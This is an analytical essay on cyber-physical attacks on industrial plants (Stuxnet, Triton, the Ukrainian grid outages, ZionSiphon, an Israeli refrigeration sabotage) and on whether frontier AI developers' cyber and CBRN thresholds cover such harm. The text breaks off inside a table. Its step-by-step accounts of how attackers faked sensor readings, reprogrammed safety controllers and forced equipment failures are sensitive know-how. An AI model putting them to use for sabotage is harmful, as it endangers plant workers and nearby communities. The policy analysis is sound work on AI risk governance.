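# Cyber-physical harm and the boundaries between AI risk domains

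## Industrial control, cyber-physical harm and the risk domains of frontier AI

A cyber-physical harm is an injury, the destruction of equipment or the loss of an essential service caused by a digital intrusion into equipment that controls a physical process, such as power generation, water treatment or a chemical reaction. Such attacks are rare, but they have happened. The Stuxnet malware wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, and the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

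Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, are relevant to cyber-physical harm because they can write code, find software flaws and explain engineering to people who never studied it. Their developers publish policies that sort severe risks into domains. The two most relevant here are cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). An attack that starts in a computer network and releases toxic gas has elements of both, but whether either domain covers it is an open question. Answering it requires some knowledge of industrial plants and the developers' policies.

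### How a plant is run

In a vessel where a chemical reaction gives off heat, for example, a sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator, here a valve that lets in more or less cooling water. The sensor then measures the new temperature, and the loop repeats. One pass through such a loop takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook on protecting industrial equipment from NIST, the US standards agency.

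The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors. Engineers write its program on a workstation and load it onto the device. Operators watch the process on displays, where they can also change the set points. An operator with no other instrument cannot tell if the displayed data are false.

When a reading leaves its normal range, an alarm sounds and the operator has to act. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for sites that handle dangerous substances, gives figures for how far a plant may rely on its control system and its operator. The lowest failure rate a plant may claim for an ordinary control system is one failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. An operator typically fails to respond correctly to one alarm in ten. If the two failures are independent,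 they will coincide about once in 114 years. But an intruder who controls both the programmable logic controller (PLC) and the operator's display can make them happen together.

Hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors and controllers separate from the control system that runs the process day to day. It compares certain measurements with fixed limits and shuts the process down to a safe state when one crosses its limit. According to NIST, these systems are typically used in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. Engineers traditionally kept them physically separate from the control system and unconnected to it. Some newer designs link or merge the two, which lets the safety system pass information to the control system, but NIST warns that a sophisticated attacker might then reach both. The degree of separation therefore has to be checked at each plant.

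Devices with no software in them back up all of these systems. A relief valve opens when pressure passes a set value, and a rupture disc does the same job by bursting. Mechanical gauges and hand-operated valves let staff monitor and control equipment without the network. HSE recommends mixing technologies in this way because a single fault can disable several electronic systems at once. It also recommends bunds, which are walls around a tank that hold a spill. Nobody can switch off a mechanical relief valve by changing software, but the valve responds only to pressure, and someone has to reach a hand-operated valve before it can be used. How much these devices would limit a given attack depends on the plant. To judge that, an engineer or an attacker needs process knowledge, which is an understanding of how a particular plant works physically and what would damage it.

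### Operational technology and information technology

Operational technology (OT) is the computers, networks and controllers that run physical equipment, while information technology (IT) refers to office systems. IT security programmes usually put the confidentiality of data first, then its integrity, then its availability. According to NIST, the priorities in OT are safety first, availability next and confidentiality last.

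An IT department can restart a faulty server and install a security patch within days. A plant that runs around the clock has to plan its outages days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the plant need to test an update before installing it. Industrial components commonly last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five years for office equipment. Some systems run for more than 20 years, long after the vendor has stopped issuing patches. Anti-malware software may not exist for a PLC.

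Old, unpatched control equipment is easier to subvert once an attacker can reach it, and it has become easier to reach because plants that once ran in isolation on proprietary technology have adopted ordinary networking and remote access. But many control networks still use unfamiliar protocols and custom programs, so skill at breaking into office networks does not automatically carry over. NIST observes that even defenders often need two kinds of expert to foresee a physical effect, one who knows the control equipment and one who knows the process. AI could change this kind of attack by supplying the knowledge of either expert.

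NIST also says that in industrial plants, safety assessments deal mainly with the physical world and security assessments with the digital one. It asks each team to learn enough about the other's work to spot problems that involve both. AI developers have divided their own risk work in a rather similar way.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger protection. The first ones appeared in late 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with a published policy. The frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the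 EU AI Act.

These frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. OpenAI (2026) added a second document in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, while keeping its older framework as the foundation. Any claim about whether a company covers a harm therefore needs a date and the name of a document.

These policies are organized by risk domain, a category of severe harm that a developer tests and safeguards separately. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the domains are CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and a fourth for AI research and misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The treatment of CBRN threats differs from company to company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one category for biological and chemical weapons but puts nuclear and radiological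 threats on a secondary list for further research. Its other two main categories are cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

Most risks don't get their own domain in frontier AI frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists the usual conditions for including one. The model must add to what existing tools already allow, the harm must be severe and large in scale, there must be a credible path to it, and it must happen too fast or be too permanent to correct afterwards. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also requires that a test can track the danger. This last condition is reasonable, since a threshold nobody can measure is of little use, but it can keep a harm off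 the main list because nobody has yet built a test for it.

Within a domain, the developer works out how someone might use a model to cause the harm, an exercise known as threat modelling. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which it has committed to stronger safeguards. Google adds an alert level, meant to warn the company before a model reaches the threshold. Developers don't need to be certain that a model has reached a threshold before they act. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. On that basis alone, it tightened the isolation of its test environments, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal projects that fell short of the new security rules.

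Thresholds in misuse domains are meant to capture uplift, the extra ability a person gains from a model beyond what other available tools and sources provide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 100 beginners can complete a harmful task with a search engine and textbooks, and 10 in 100 can do it with a new model. The uplift is eight percentage points. If 9 in 100 can already do it with a rival's model on the market, the uplift over that model is one point. The choice of baseline can therefore decide the result, and developers choose differently. Google compares against a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's biological and chemical threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Microsoft, by the Frontier Model Forum's account, includes currently available models in its baseline. The Forum acknowledges that a moving baseline creates a danger it calls "risk creep", in which many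 small steps, none alarming by itself, can add up to a large one.

Safeguards fall into two groups. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief can strip out whatever protections the developer built in. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model while the developer runs it. For example, the plans Anthropic published in October 2024 combined access checks, classifiers (smaller models that screen questions and answers as they pass), slower monitoring after the fact, and a procedure for closing newly found ways around the rules. Anthropic designed these particularly against CBRN misuse, which matters because a classifier catches what its makers trained it to recognise.

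*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case, roughly, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The paper divides a safety case into four parts: the scope in which the argument holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. A safety case covers one model, whereas a framework covers all of a company's frontier models. Google requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical levels.

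The wording of a safety case's objective matters a great deal for harms that fall between domains. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer has to show that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. A toxic release on that scale would count, whatever domain it belonged to. A safety case that only checked the framework's list of thresholds would miss any harm the list left out, which is one reason Buhl and colleagues want developers to justify the list as well as their adherence to it. They also report the criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, and concede that there is little empirical evidence the method works.

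### Why developers divide risk by domain

The case for dividing AI risks into domains is mostly practical. Judging whether a model helps someone make a pathogen takes biologists and laboratory tasks, while security engineers need a practice network to judge whether it can break into a server. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat modelling as work that AI researchers do with specialists from each field. Some knowledge is also restricted, and OpenAI allows for handling classified information with the US government in its nuclear and radiological work.

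The defences differ too. Google recommends the same level of security for model weights in its CBRN and cyber domains, but for different reasons. It argues that defences against some CBRN threats are hard to build, while automated defence and social adaptation can partly offset the threat of cyberattacks. The argument about cyberattacks fits software better than it fits a plant that has 15-year-old controllers and must schedule its outages.

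Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to sorting risks into categories. They argue in *SoK* that classifying by type of attack, stage of development or kind of asset misses how problems spread from one system to the next, including from IT into OT. They are criticising the research literature on AI security, and their worked example is a grid operator whose own AI assistant gives bad advice after someone tampers with its sources. That is a different problem from an outsider using a chatbot to plan an attack, so the paper supports the criticism of developers' risk domains only indirectly. It does give a good reason to trace a harm from start to finish before deciding which category it belongs in.

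### The test scenario and the three gaps

The running example is a person with no plant experience who uses a model to help break into a chemical plant's controls and cause a toxic release. The digital means point to the cyber domain, while the chemical injury points to CBRN. Yet nobody has made or bought a chemical weapon, because the plant already stored the substance on site for ordinary commercial reasons. To succeed, the person would have to get into the network, reach the OT, understand the process, and overcome any remaining protection from the safety instrumented system and the mechanical devices. The example is meant to test coverage, not to estimate how likely such an attack is.

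A harm like this can fall between domains in three ways.

- **No text names it.** Neither the cyber threshold nor the CBRN threshold mentions physical damage from an intrusion. This takes some care to establish, since a general phrase can include a harm that it does not mention.
- **A text names it, but no test measures it.** OpenAI offers a neighbouring example. It promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats, but gives priority to biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for the whole category, on the ground that biological threats are potentially worse. A model's skill with pathogens is weak evidence about its skill with reactor controls.
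- **A developer measures it, but no safeguard acts on it.** The result may sit below the threshold, so that no new protection is due. Or the protections may be looking for something else, as when a classifier trained on weapons chemistry passes a question about a PLC program.

The answers can differ. A model that reliably refuses to help break into networks would stop the test scenario at its first step, even if its developer had never considered chemical plants. How much protection this gives depends on which step the person needs help with. Someone who already has access to the network, or gets it with other tools, still needs process knowledge, and their questions about how a plant works would look much like an engineering student's.

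## What past attacks on industrial plants required

To damage a plant through its computers, an attacker has to get into the network, reach the controllers, understand the process, get past the protective layers and cause the physical effect. These steps call for people with different skills. Breaking into an office network takes ordinary hacking skills, reprogramming a controller takes knowledge of industrial equipment, and deciding what the controller should do takes knowledge of the process.

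The steps don't have to come in that order. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a technical study of the Stuxnet malware, Langner (2013) argues that a capable attacker works backwards from the physical damage. The attacker first looks for something in the process that breaks easily, then for the control equipment that could break it, and then for a way in.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. The plant spins uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges, linked in groups called cascades, and their rotors are fragile. Iran used an old centrifuge design that broke constantly, so it built a protection system that shut off failing centrifuges and released excess gas pressure while the others kept running. SecurityWeek attributes Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and Langner notes that several high-ranking officials seemed eager to discuss the operation with a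 *New York Times* reporter.

Stuxnet had two main versions. The older one closed valves to raise the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) traces this version's development to November 2005 and its first known appearance to November 2007. The newer version, which Langner dates to 2009, changed the speed of the rotors instead.

**Getting in.** To spread the older version, somebody had to give an engineer an infected project file for the Siemens software used to program controllers, or install the malware directly on the engineer's computer. Langner suspects that the attackers later lost this access, because the 2009 version could copy itself across local networks and USB sticks. It also used several zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor) and stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate software. The security company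 Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran (McCaney, 2011, *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites*). Langner thinks that contractors then unknowingly carried the malware into the plant. They had legitimate access, and their security was much weaker than the plant's.

**Reaching the controllers** was comparatively simple once the malware was on an engineer's computer, since engineers use that computer to load programs onto controllers. According to Langner, Stuxnet used no zero-days at this stage, only the products' intended features, which may stay in place for years, whereas a vendor can fix a bug within weeks. The attackers did need to know the Siemens equipment very well. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes one of Stuxnet's components as the first rootkit for a PLC, meaning software that hides the attacker's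 changes from anyone inspecting the device.

**Understanding the process** was probably the most expensive step. For the pressure attack, the attackers had to account for the valves at both ends of a cascade and for small, separate controllers that would otherwise have let the excess gas escape. Langner argues that nobody could have learned all this by studying the plant's network traffic and computer settings, so the attackers must have had other intelligence on its design. He also infers from the code's complexity that they tested the attack on a working cascade, filled with real uranium gas because empty centrifuges respond quite differently. A test site like that is out of reach for criminals and terrorists. Press reports support his inference. The *New York Times* reported in January 2011 on tests with centrifuges at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, and in 2012 its reporter David Sanger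 described tests on replica centrifuges in the United States.

The knowledge could also go out of date. Iran changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades over time, and Langner says these changes would have made the pressure attack useless.

**Getting past the protective layers.** The older version of Stuxnet targeted the protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so that operators' screens and software alarms both received normal values. The 2009 version, which attacked rotor speed, just suspended the controller's usual program, and any display that relied on that program would have kept showing the last normal speed. Many accounts say this version also replayed recorded readings, which Langner says is a mistake. It left the protection system able to isolate broken centrifuges. Langner takes this as evidence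 that the attackers wanted to wear the machines out and frustrate the engineers, not to destroy everything at once.

**Causing the effect.** How much damage Stuxnet did is still uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security, which tracks nuclear programmes, examined whether it had destroyed 1,000 centrifuges. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency had said up to 10 per cent of these centrifuges could fail in a normal year. Langner reports that about 4,000 were running in the summer of 2010, so at that rate 1,000 would normally fail in about two and a half years. But the plant replaced broken machines quickly, and its output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, which would have masked any effect.

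Langner estimates that Stuxnet set the Iranian programme back two years. He also concedes that nobody knows how many controllers it infected, and that the problems inspectors noticed in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. The code is good evidence of the attackers' intent but much weaker evidence of the attack's effects.

### Triton

In 2017 intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia tried to reprogram its safety instrumented system, which handles emergency shutdowns. Mandiant, then owned by the security company FireEye, investigated the attack. FireEye named the malware Triton, and the industrial security company Dragos calls it Trisis. According to the security research blog samvartaka (2018), Dragos found the malware in use against at least one victim in the Middle East in mid-November 2017, and FireEye published its own report the next month.

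The attackers first got into the distributed control system, the network of controllers and operator stations that runs a large plant. From there they reached the safety controllers, a Schneider Electric product line called Triconex. These controllers have a physical key switch that can block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allows it. The attackers also needed software that could communicate with the safety controllers in their proprietary protocol, which required someone to study the equipment closely.

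The same group spent almost a year inside the network of a second victim, which FireEye disclosed in April 2019, before it reached the safety system's engineering workstation. FireEye, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Triton industrial malware group still active researchers warn*, said that attackers on industrial systems typically need years because they have to learn the target's process and build custom tools. The group often used its own tools even for jobs that common hacking tools could do, such as collecting passwords. The researchers think it did so to avoid antivirus software.

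**Understanding the process.** There is little evidence about how well the attackers understood the chemical process. Investigators recovered the tool for rewriting the safety controllers, but no component that would have pushed the process itself into danger. The attackers clearly understood Triconex controllers, but this does not show that they knew which temperature or pressure would wreck this particular plant. They may have had that knowledge and not yet used it, or they may still have been collecting it.

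The attackers had to get past the plant's protective layers, and the attack failed at this step. Triconex controllers run the same program on several processors at once and compare the results. Mandiant found that the attackers' code had failed one of these checks. Safety controllers are designed to stop the process when this happens, so the plant shut down. Designers built the comparison to catch hardware faults, but it happened to catch a sabotage attempt. With fewer programming mistakes, the attackers might have gone unnoticed.

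Another reason the plant did not explode is that disabling a safety system doesn't cause an explosion by itself. Something else still has to drive the process out of its safe range. An ordinary fault might eventually do that, and so could an attacker who also had access to the distributed control system. These attackers had that access, but nobody has shown that they tried to use it this way.

#### What the attackers intended

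In a passage that Security Affairs quotes, FireEye expressed only "moderate confidence" that the attacker had shut the plant down by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage. Its main argument, as Tripwire explains it, was that the attacker could already have stopped the plant from the distributed control system but went on to the safety controllers. An attacker who only wanted to interrupt production would have had no reason to do that. This is a good argument that the aim was not simple disruption, but it fits equally well with an attack planned for that year or a capability that a state wanted to keep in reserve.

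In October 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian state research institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, for building tools that made the attack possible. In March 2022 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, an institute employee. The indictment alleges that he and others worked on the Saudi intrusion between May and September 2017, that the malware set off two emergency shutdowns, and that its design would have let them damage the plant and injure people nearby. It also alleges that Gladkikh later researched US refineries and tried to hack the company that ran them.

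Gladkikh has never stood trial, so no court has tested these claims. Even if the malware could have injured people, as alleged, that would not show that anyone had decided to use it that way. Triton is the known case closest to the test scenario. If the US account is right, even a state institute's staff got only as far as the fourth step, where they failed.

### The Ukrainian grid attacks

Cutting off electricity takes much less process knowledge than wrecking a centrifuge. Opening a circuit breaker disconnects part of the grid, and grid operators do this routinely.

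On 23 December 2015 intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for several hours. The attackers had sent infected emails to employees months earlier, collected passwords and used them to enter the control network through the companies' remote access. They then opened the breakers from the operators' control software, and some operators watched the cursor move without being able to stop it. The attackers disabled devices that connected the control rooms to the substations and flooded a call centre with calls to slow the recovery. The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand.

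The attackers spent most of their months of preparation on the first two steps. They had to learn how each company's control software worked, but the breakers were labelled in the software. No protective device intervened, since an open breaker isn't a dangerous condition. Staff could still run the equipment manually, which limited the harm.

The second attack, on 17 December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time malware, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, sent the commands to a transmission substation. The attackers still had to gather local information because, as Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* points out, Industroyer read the details of its target from a separate configuration file. In a later analysis, Dragos argued that the outage was only meant to be the first stage. The malware also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect a line when the current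 becomes dangerous, but an error in its code prevented this. Had it succeeded, operators restoring power by hand could have unintentionally damaged the equipment. As with Triton, the attackers failed when they tampered with the protective layer, and the more serious harm is inferred from code that did not work.

### Fast16

Fast16 is older than any of these attacks and never touched a controller. Its main components date from 2005, but the security company SentinelOne only described it publicly in April 2026. Fast16 altered the results of engineering simulations. It is a borderline case of cyber-physical harm because it affected the calculations behind a physical object rather than the equipment that runs a process.

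According to Security Boulevard's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* (2026), fast16 spread between Windows computers by very ordinary means, using shared folders with weak or default passwords. Spreading also helped hide the sabotage, because an engineer who rechecked a doubtful result on another infected machine would get the same wrong answer.

The sabotage was far more specialised. Symantec's researchers found that fast16 acted only on certain simulations of high explosives, and only when the simulated material reached a density that uranium attains inside an implosion bomb (The Hacker News, *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations*, 2026). Its developers therefore had to understand both nuclear weapon design and the inner workings of commercial simulation software, which very few people do.

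A plant's usual protective layers did not apply here, since a relief valve cannot correct a wrong calculation. The only protection was that an engineer might notice an odd result, and the errors were small enough to go unnoticed.

The likely target was Iran's nuclear weapons programme, but the public evidence is circumstantial and rests largely on reports that Iran used LS-DYNA, one of the affected programs. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a quarterly review by the industrial security team of a Russian antivirus company, notes that fast16's developers kept adding support for other versions of the simulation software. That suggests somebody was using fast16. It is unknown whether it delayed a weapon or led anyone to build something that failed.

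### Two cases from Israel

ZionSiphon is malware apparently built to poison drinking water. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a sample first appeared on 29 June 2025 on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files. The security company Darktrace published an analysis in April 2026. The code contains the names of Israeli water and desalination plants, along with functions for raising chlorine and pressure. It has never worked, because a mistake in its check for an Israeli target makes it delete itself.

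Darktrace warned that a corrected version could do real damage. Two industrial security companies disagreed. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* concludes that the deletion error is one of many faults. The malware looks for programs and files that don't exist at any desalination plant, and Dragos thinks a language model probably made them up. A working version would take months of research into desalination and the particular victim, and probably an earlier break-in at the plant to collect the details it needs.

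Nozomi Networks reached a similar view and explained why the malware might have done little even if it had worked. Modbus, a common industrial protocol, doesn't label what each stored value means, and the arrangement differs from plant to plant, so the malware tried to guess the meaning of values from their size. Even if it had changed the right values, a dosing pump can only deliver what its size allows. In Nozomi's example, a pump built to add two parts per million of a chemical to the plant's normal flow cannot suddenly add a thousand. Water quality monitors, hardware interlocks (devices that block a dangerous combination of actions) and staff would also stand in the way. These are general arguments about well-run plants, and Nozomi admits that water security is underfunded, but they do show that poisoning the water would take much more than a command to raise the chlorine.

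In 2026 an attack on an Israeli food producer caused physical damage, according to ThreatCluster's *The War Between Wars*. The first sign of trouble was that the plant's cold rooms, which used carbon dioxide as a refrigerant, were getting warmer and food was spoiling. The engineers expected to find a dead compressor, but an intruder had changed the controllers' settings and safety limits and held certain valves open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors, which are built to take in gas, and destroyed them.

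Anomali, a threat intelligence company, puts the number of lost compressors at three. It says the attackers used valid login details and needed no malware to cause the physical damage, although investigators found a disk-wiping program on the same network. The attackers also changed the central controller's password, so the operators could no longer manage the system. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, the repairs then took engineers most of a week, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. Profero, which handled the response, blames Cyber Isnaad Front, which Help Net Security describes as a persona directed by the Iranian state.

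Kaspersky ICS CERT was surprised by how well the attackers understood refrigeration, including the weak points in its safety functions. The attack also released refrigerant into the air, so it is a small-scale example of one feature of the test scenario, the release of a substance already on site. But the attackers caused the release by breaking a cooling system, which apparently required no knowledge of toxic chemicals.

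### Has process knowledge kept these attacks rare?

The table sets out the cases by step. "Protection" includes safety systems, alarms and the people watching the process.

| Case | Getting in | Reaching the controllers | Understanding the process | Getting past protection | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast16, from 2005 | Weak passwords on shared folders | Not needed | Nuclear weapon design and simulation software | Small errors, repeated on other machines | Unknown |
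| Stuxnet, from 2007 | Infected project files, later zero-days; probably via contractors | Engineers' computers and normal product features | Detailed plant intelligence and probably a full test site | False readings in the older version | Probably damaged centrifuges; number uncertain |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Infected emails and stolen passwords | Operators' own control software | Modest; months of observation | Little to overcome | Power cut of several hours |
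| Ukraine, 2016 | Intrusion into the grid operator's network | Purpose-built malware | Details of one substation | Apparent attempt on relays failed | Power cut of about an hour |
| Triton, 2017 | Long, careful intrusion | Control system, then safety controllers | Unclear; deep knowledge of the safety controllers | Failed an internal check | Two emergency shutdowns |
| ZionSiphon, found 2025 | USB sticks | Incomplete code | Almost none | Never reached | None |
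| Israeli food plant, 2026 | Valid login details | Direct access to settings | Good knowledge of refrigeration | Changed safety limits and locked operators out | Destroyed compressors and released refrigerant |

Help Net Security argues that process knowledge has been the scarce ingredient for twenty years. It compares the food plant with ZionSiphon and attributes the whole difference to knowledge of the machinery. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because ZionSiphon's developers also made basic programming mistakes. Dragos found faults even in its routines for infecting USB sticks and deleting itself. Either the bad code or the lack of engineering knowledge might have been enough to make ZionSiphon fail.

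Many intruders reach controllers and then do very little, which is better evidence for the thesis. In 2023 a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard got into PLCs in several US states, many of a type common in water utilities, and left a political message on the screens, according to a US government advisory published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. In 2026 attackers reached exposed PLCs in the United States without a zero-day. They connected using the manufacturer's own configuration software, copied project files and falsified what operators saw on their displays. In *Implications of Recent CISA Disclosures on Iranian OT System Targeting*, Slowik (2026) attributes this campaign to CyberAv3ngers, the group that left the message in 2023.

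Cato Networks, a network security company, counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices in 70 countries between September and November 2025, according to Help Net Security. The attempts to change data all came from a single machine. This also suggests that hacking skill is not the main obstacle. If it were, fewer people should reach the controllers, and a larger share of them should do damage.

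Intruders may also choose to stop at that point. Attackers with a political message can get attention without killing anyone, and a government that could wreck a plant has reason to fear retaliation. Criminals can make money by encrypting office computers, without learning how the plant works. Help Net Security says that the wish to destroy plants is common, but a failed attack is poor evidence of how badly the attacker wanted it to succeed. Past attacks therefore don't show whether intruders lacked the knowledge to go further or chose not to.

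The thesis also fits some harms better than others. Interrupting a service can be fairly easy, as the 2015 power cut showed. CTech reported another Israeli case in which attackers used simple methods to get into a supermarket's refrigeration and defrost its stock. Destroying equipment or releasing a dangerous substance usually takes more understanding, because the attacker has to push the process into a state its designers tried to prevent.

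Attackers need to understand a plant's control equipment as well as its physical process. Triton and the 2016 attack in Ukraine failed because of errors in software written for specialised equipment, and there is no sign that ignorance of chemistry or power engineering was to blame. Attackers seem to be developing this knowledge of equipment, as Slowik reports that the CyberAv3ngers campaign now includes uploading project files meant to override safety-critical logic.

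The sample is also tiny, and it leaves out attacks that remain secret, so successful attacks may be more common than the public record suggests. Fast16 went unexplained for two decades. Victims don't always confirm damage either. SecurityWeek reported that after a hacking group released a video of a fire on a steel production line in Iran, one steel company said it had stopped work because of cyberattacks, but two other plants named as targets acknowledged no damage.

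Hacking skill alone has often been enough to reach a controller and sometimes to interrupt a service, but the clearest cases of destroyed equipment also involved people who understood the machinery. Langner doubts that destroying equipment will always require a government. Natanz was a unique and secret plant, whereas power stations and chemical plants mostly use standard control products from a handful of vendors. An attacker who accepts a high failure rate could reuse the same methods at many such sites without needing a replica of each one.

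That argument works best for knowledge that carries over from one plant to another. Any refrigeration engineer knows that liquid can ruin a compressor, and textbooks explain why. But Dragos and Nozomi both think an attacker would usually have to get local knowledge from the victim, such as which valve to move and which interlock would stop it. Kaspersky ICS CERT expects AI to make up for what today's attackers lack. In the test scenario, a model could explain the general chemistry and engineering to a beginner straight away. The beginner would still need the plant's own drawings and control programs, and could then ask the model what they mean.

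## Whether cyber thresholds cover physical damage

Most cyber thresholds describe a hacking skill, such as finding unknown flaws in software, and developers define the resulting harm separately, if at all. Most thresholds therefore don't specify damage of any kind, so it is slightly inaccurate to say that they cover only digital damage. For an industrial plant, this matters less than whether the thresholds describe the skills an attacker would need.

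### What triggers a threshold

OpenAI's two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, date from April 2025. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up. It could do this by automating a whole operation against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened "real-world critical systems" without human help, or if, given only a goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets.

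The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects its members' threshold wording as of January 2026. Amazon's threshold covers much the same skills. A model meets it by helping a moderately skilled hacker discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. Meta lists outcomes instead: the automated takeover of a well-protected company network, the automated exploitation of serious zero-days in popular software before anyone can patch them, and widespread economic damage from scams. These outcomes are all digital or financial, so the claim about digital damage fits Meta best.

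Microsoft's wording comes closest to describing a cyber-physical harm. Its High level applies when a model gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help with "highly disruptive or destructive cyber-attacks, including on critical infrastructure". But the examples that follow are zero-days and complex malware, and the higher Critical level doesn't mention infrastructure.

Google defines its cyber threshold by expected harm. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, sets the level at "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition doesn't mention infrastructure, but it also isn't tied to any particular hacking skill, so help with a cyber attack that wrecks a chemical plant could count.

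Smaller companies have been more explicit about physical and poorly protected targets. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, compared a wider group of developers. Magic, which builds AI for programming, wrote in 2024 that a model would be critical if it gave a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a threshold that includes automated attacks on unsecured targets that could cause critical damage.

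Anthropic's main policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer has a cyber threshold. Until Anthropic rewrote the whole document in February 2026, it listed the ability to enhance or automate "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as a concern. Version 3.4, in force since July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research. The policy covers the catastrophic risks Anthropic prioritises most, and Anthropic deals with legal requirements in separate documents. According to Jackson and colleagues, one of those documents sorts cyber risks into tiers by novelty, persistence and degree of automation.

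As of August 2025, xAI had no cyber threshold either, although its definition of catastrophic misuse included cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. It relied on a basic policy of refusing harmful requests and planned to publish thresholds later.

Jackson and colleagues list four developers whose thresholds involve attacks on infrastructure: OpenAI, Microsoft, Magic and xAI. That count is generous, because OpenAI refers only to "critical systems" and xAI mentions infrastructure attacks in its definition of harm.

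### How much harm counts as severe

The Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's legal-compliance document of May 2026, has a much lower threshold. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. xAI's threshold was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. Anthropic gives no figure and describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

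Suppose a toxic release killed 200 people. It would be severe under xAI's definition and OpenAI's newer document, but under OpenAI's older document only if it also injured thousands or caused enormous financial losses. It would be far smaller than Anthropic's examples. Google has a lower level for attacks that cause "significant but not severe harm", but only in its CBRN domain, so it might address the release as a chemical threat but not as a cyberattack.

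All the definitions of harm that include numbers count deaths, which is direct evidence that developers don't limit cyber harm to data. But a definition doesn't trigger safeguards by itself.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because policies used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks outside the preset categories. The scores measure written commitments, not practice, and they predate the 2026 rewrites. They still point to a weakness, because few companies had committed to a process that might find a harm that falls between categories.

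| Developer and date | What triggers the cyber threshold | Infrastructure or industrial systems named? | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Automating attacks or exploit-finding (High); zero-days or new attacks on hardened targets without human help (Critical) | "Critical systems" only | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
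| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Nearly the same two levels, as tiers 2 and 3 | "Critical systems" only | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
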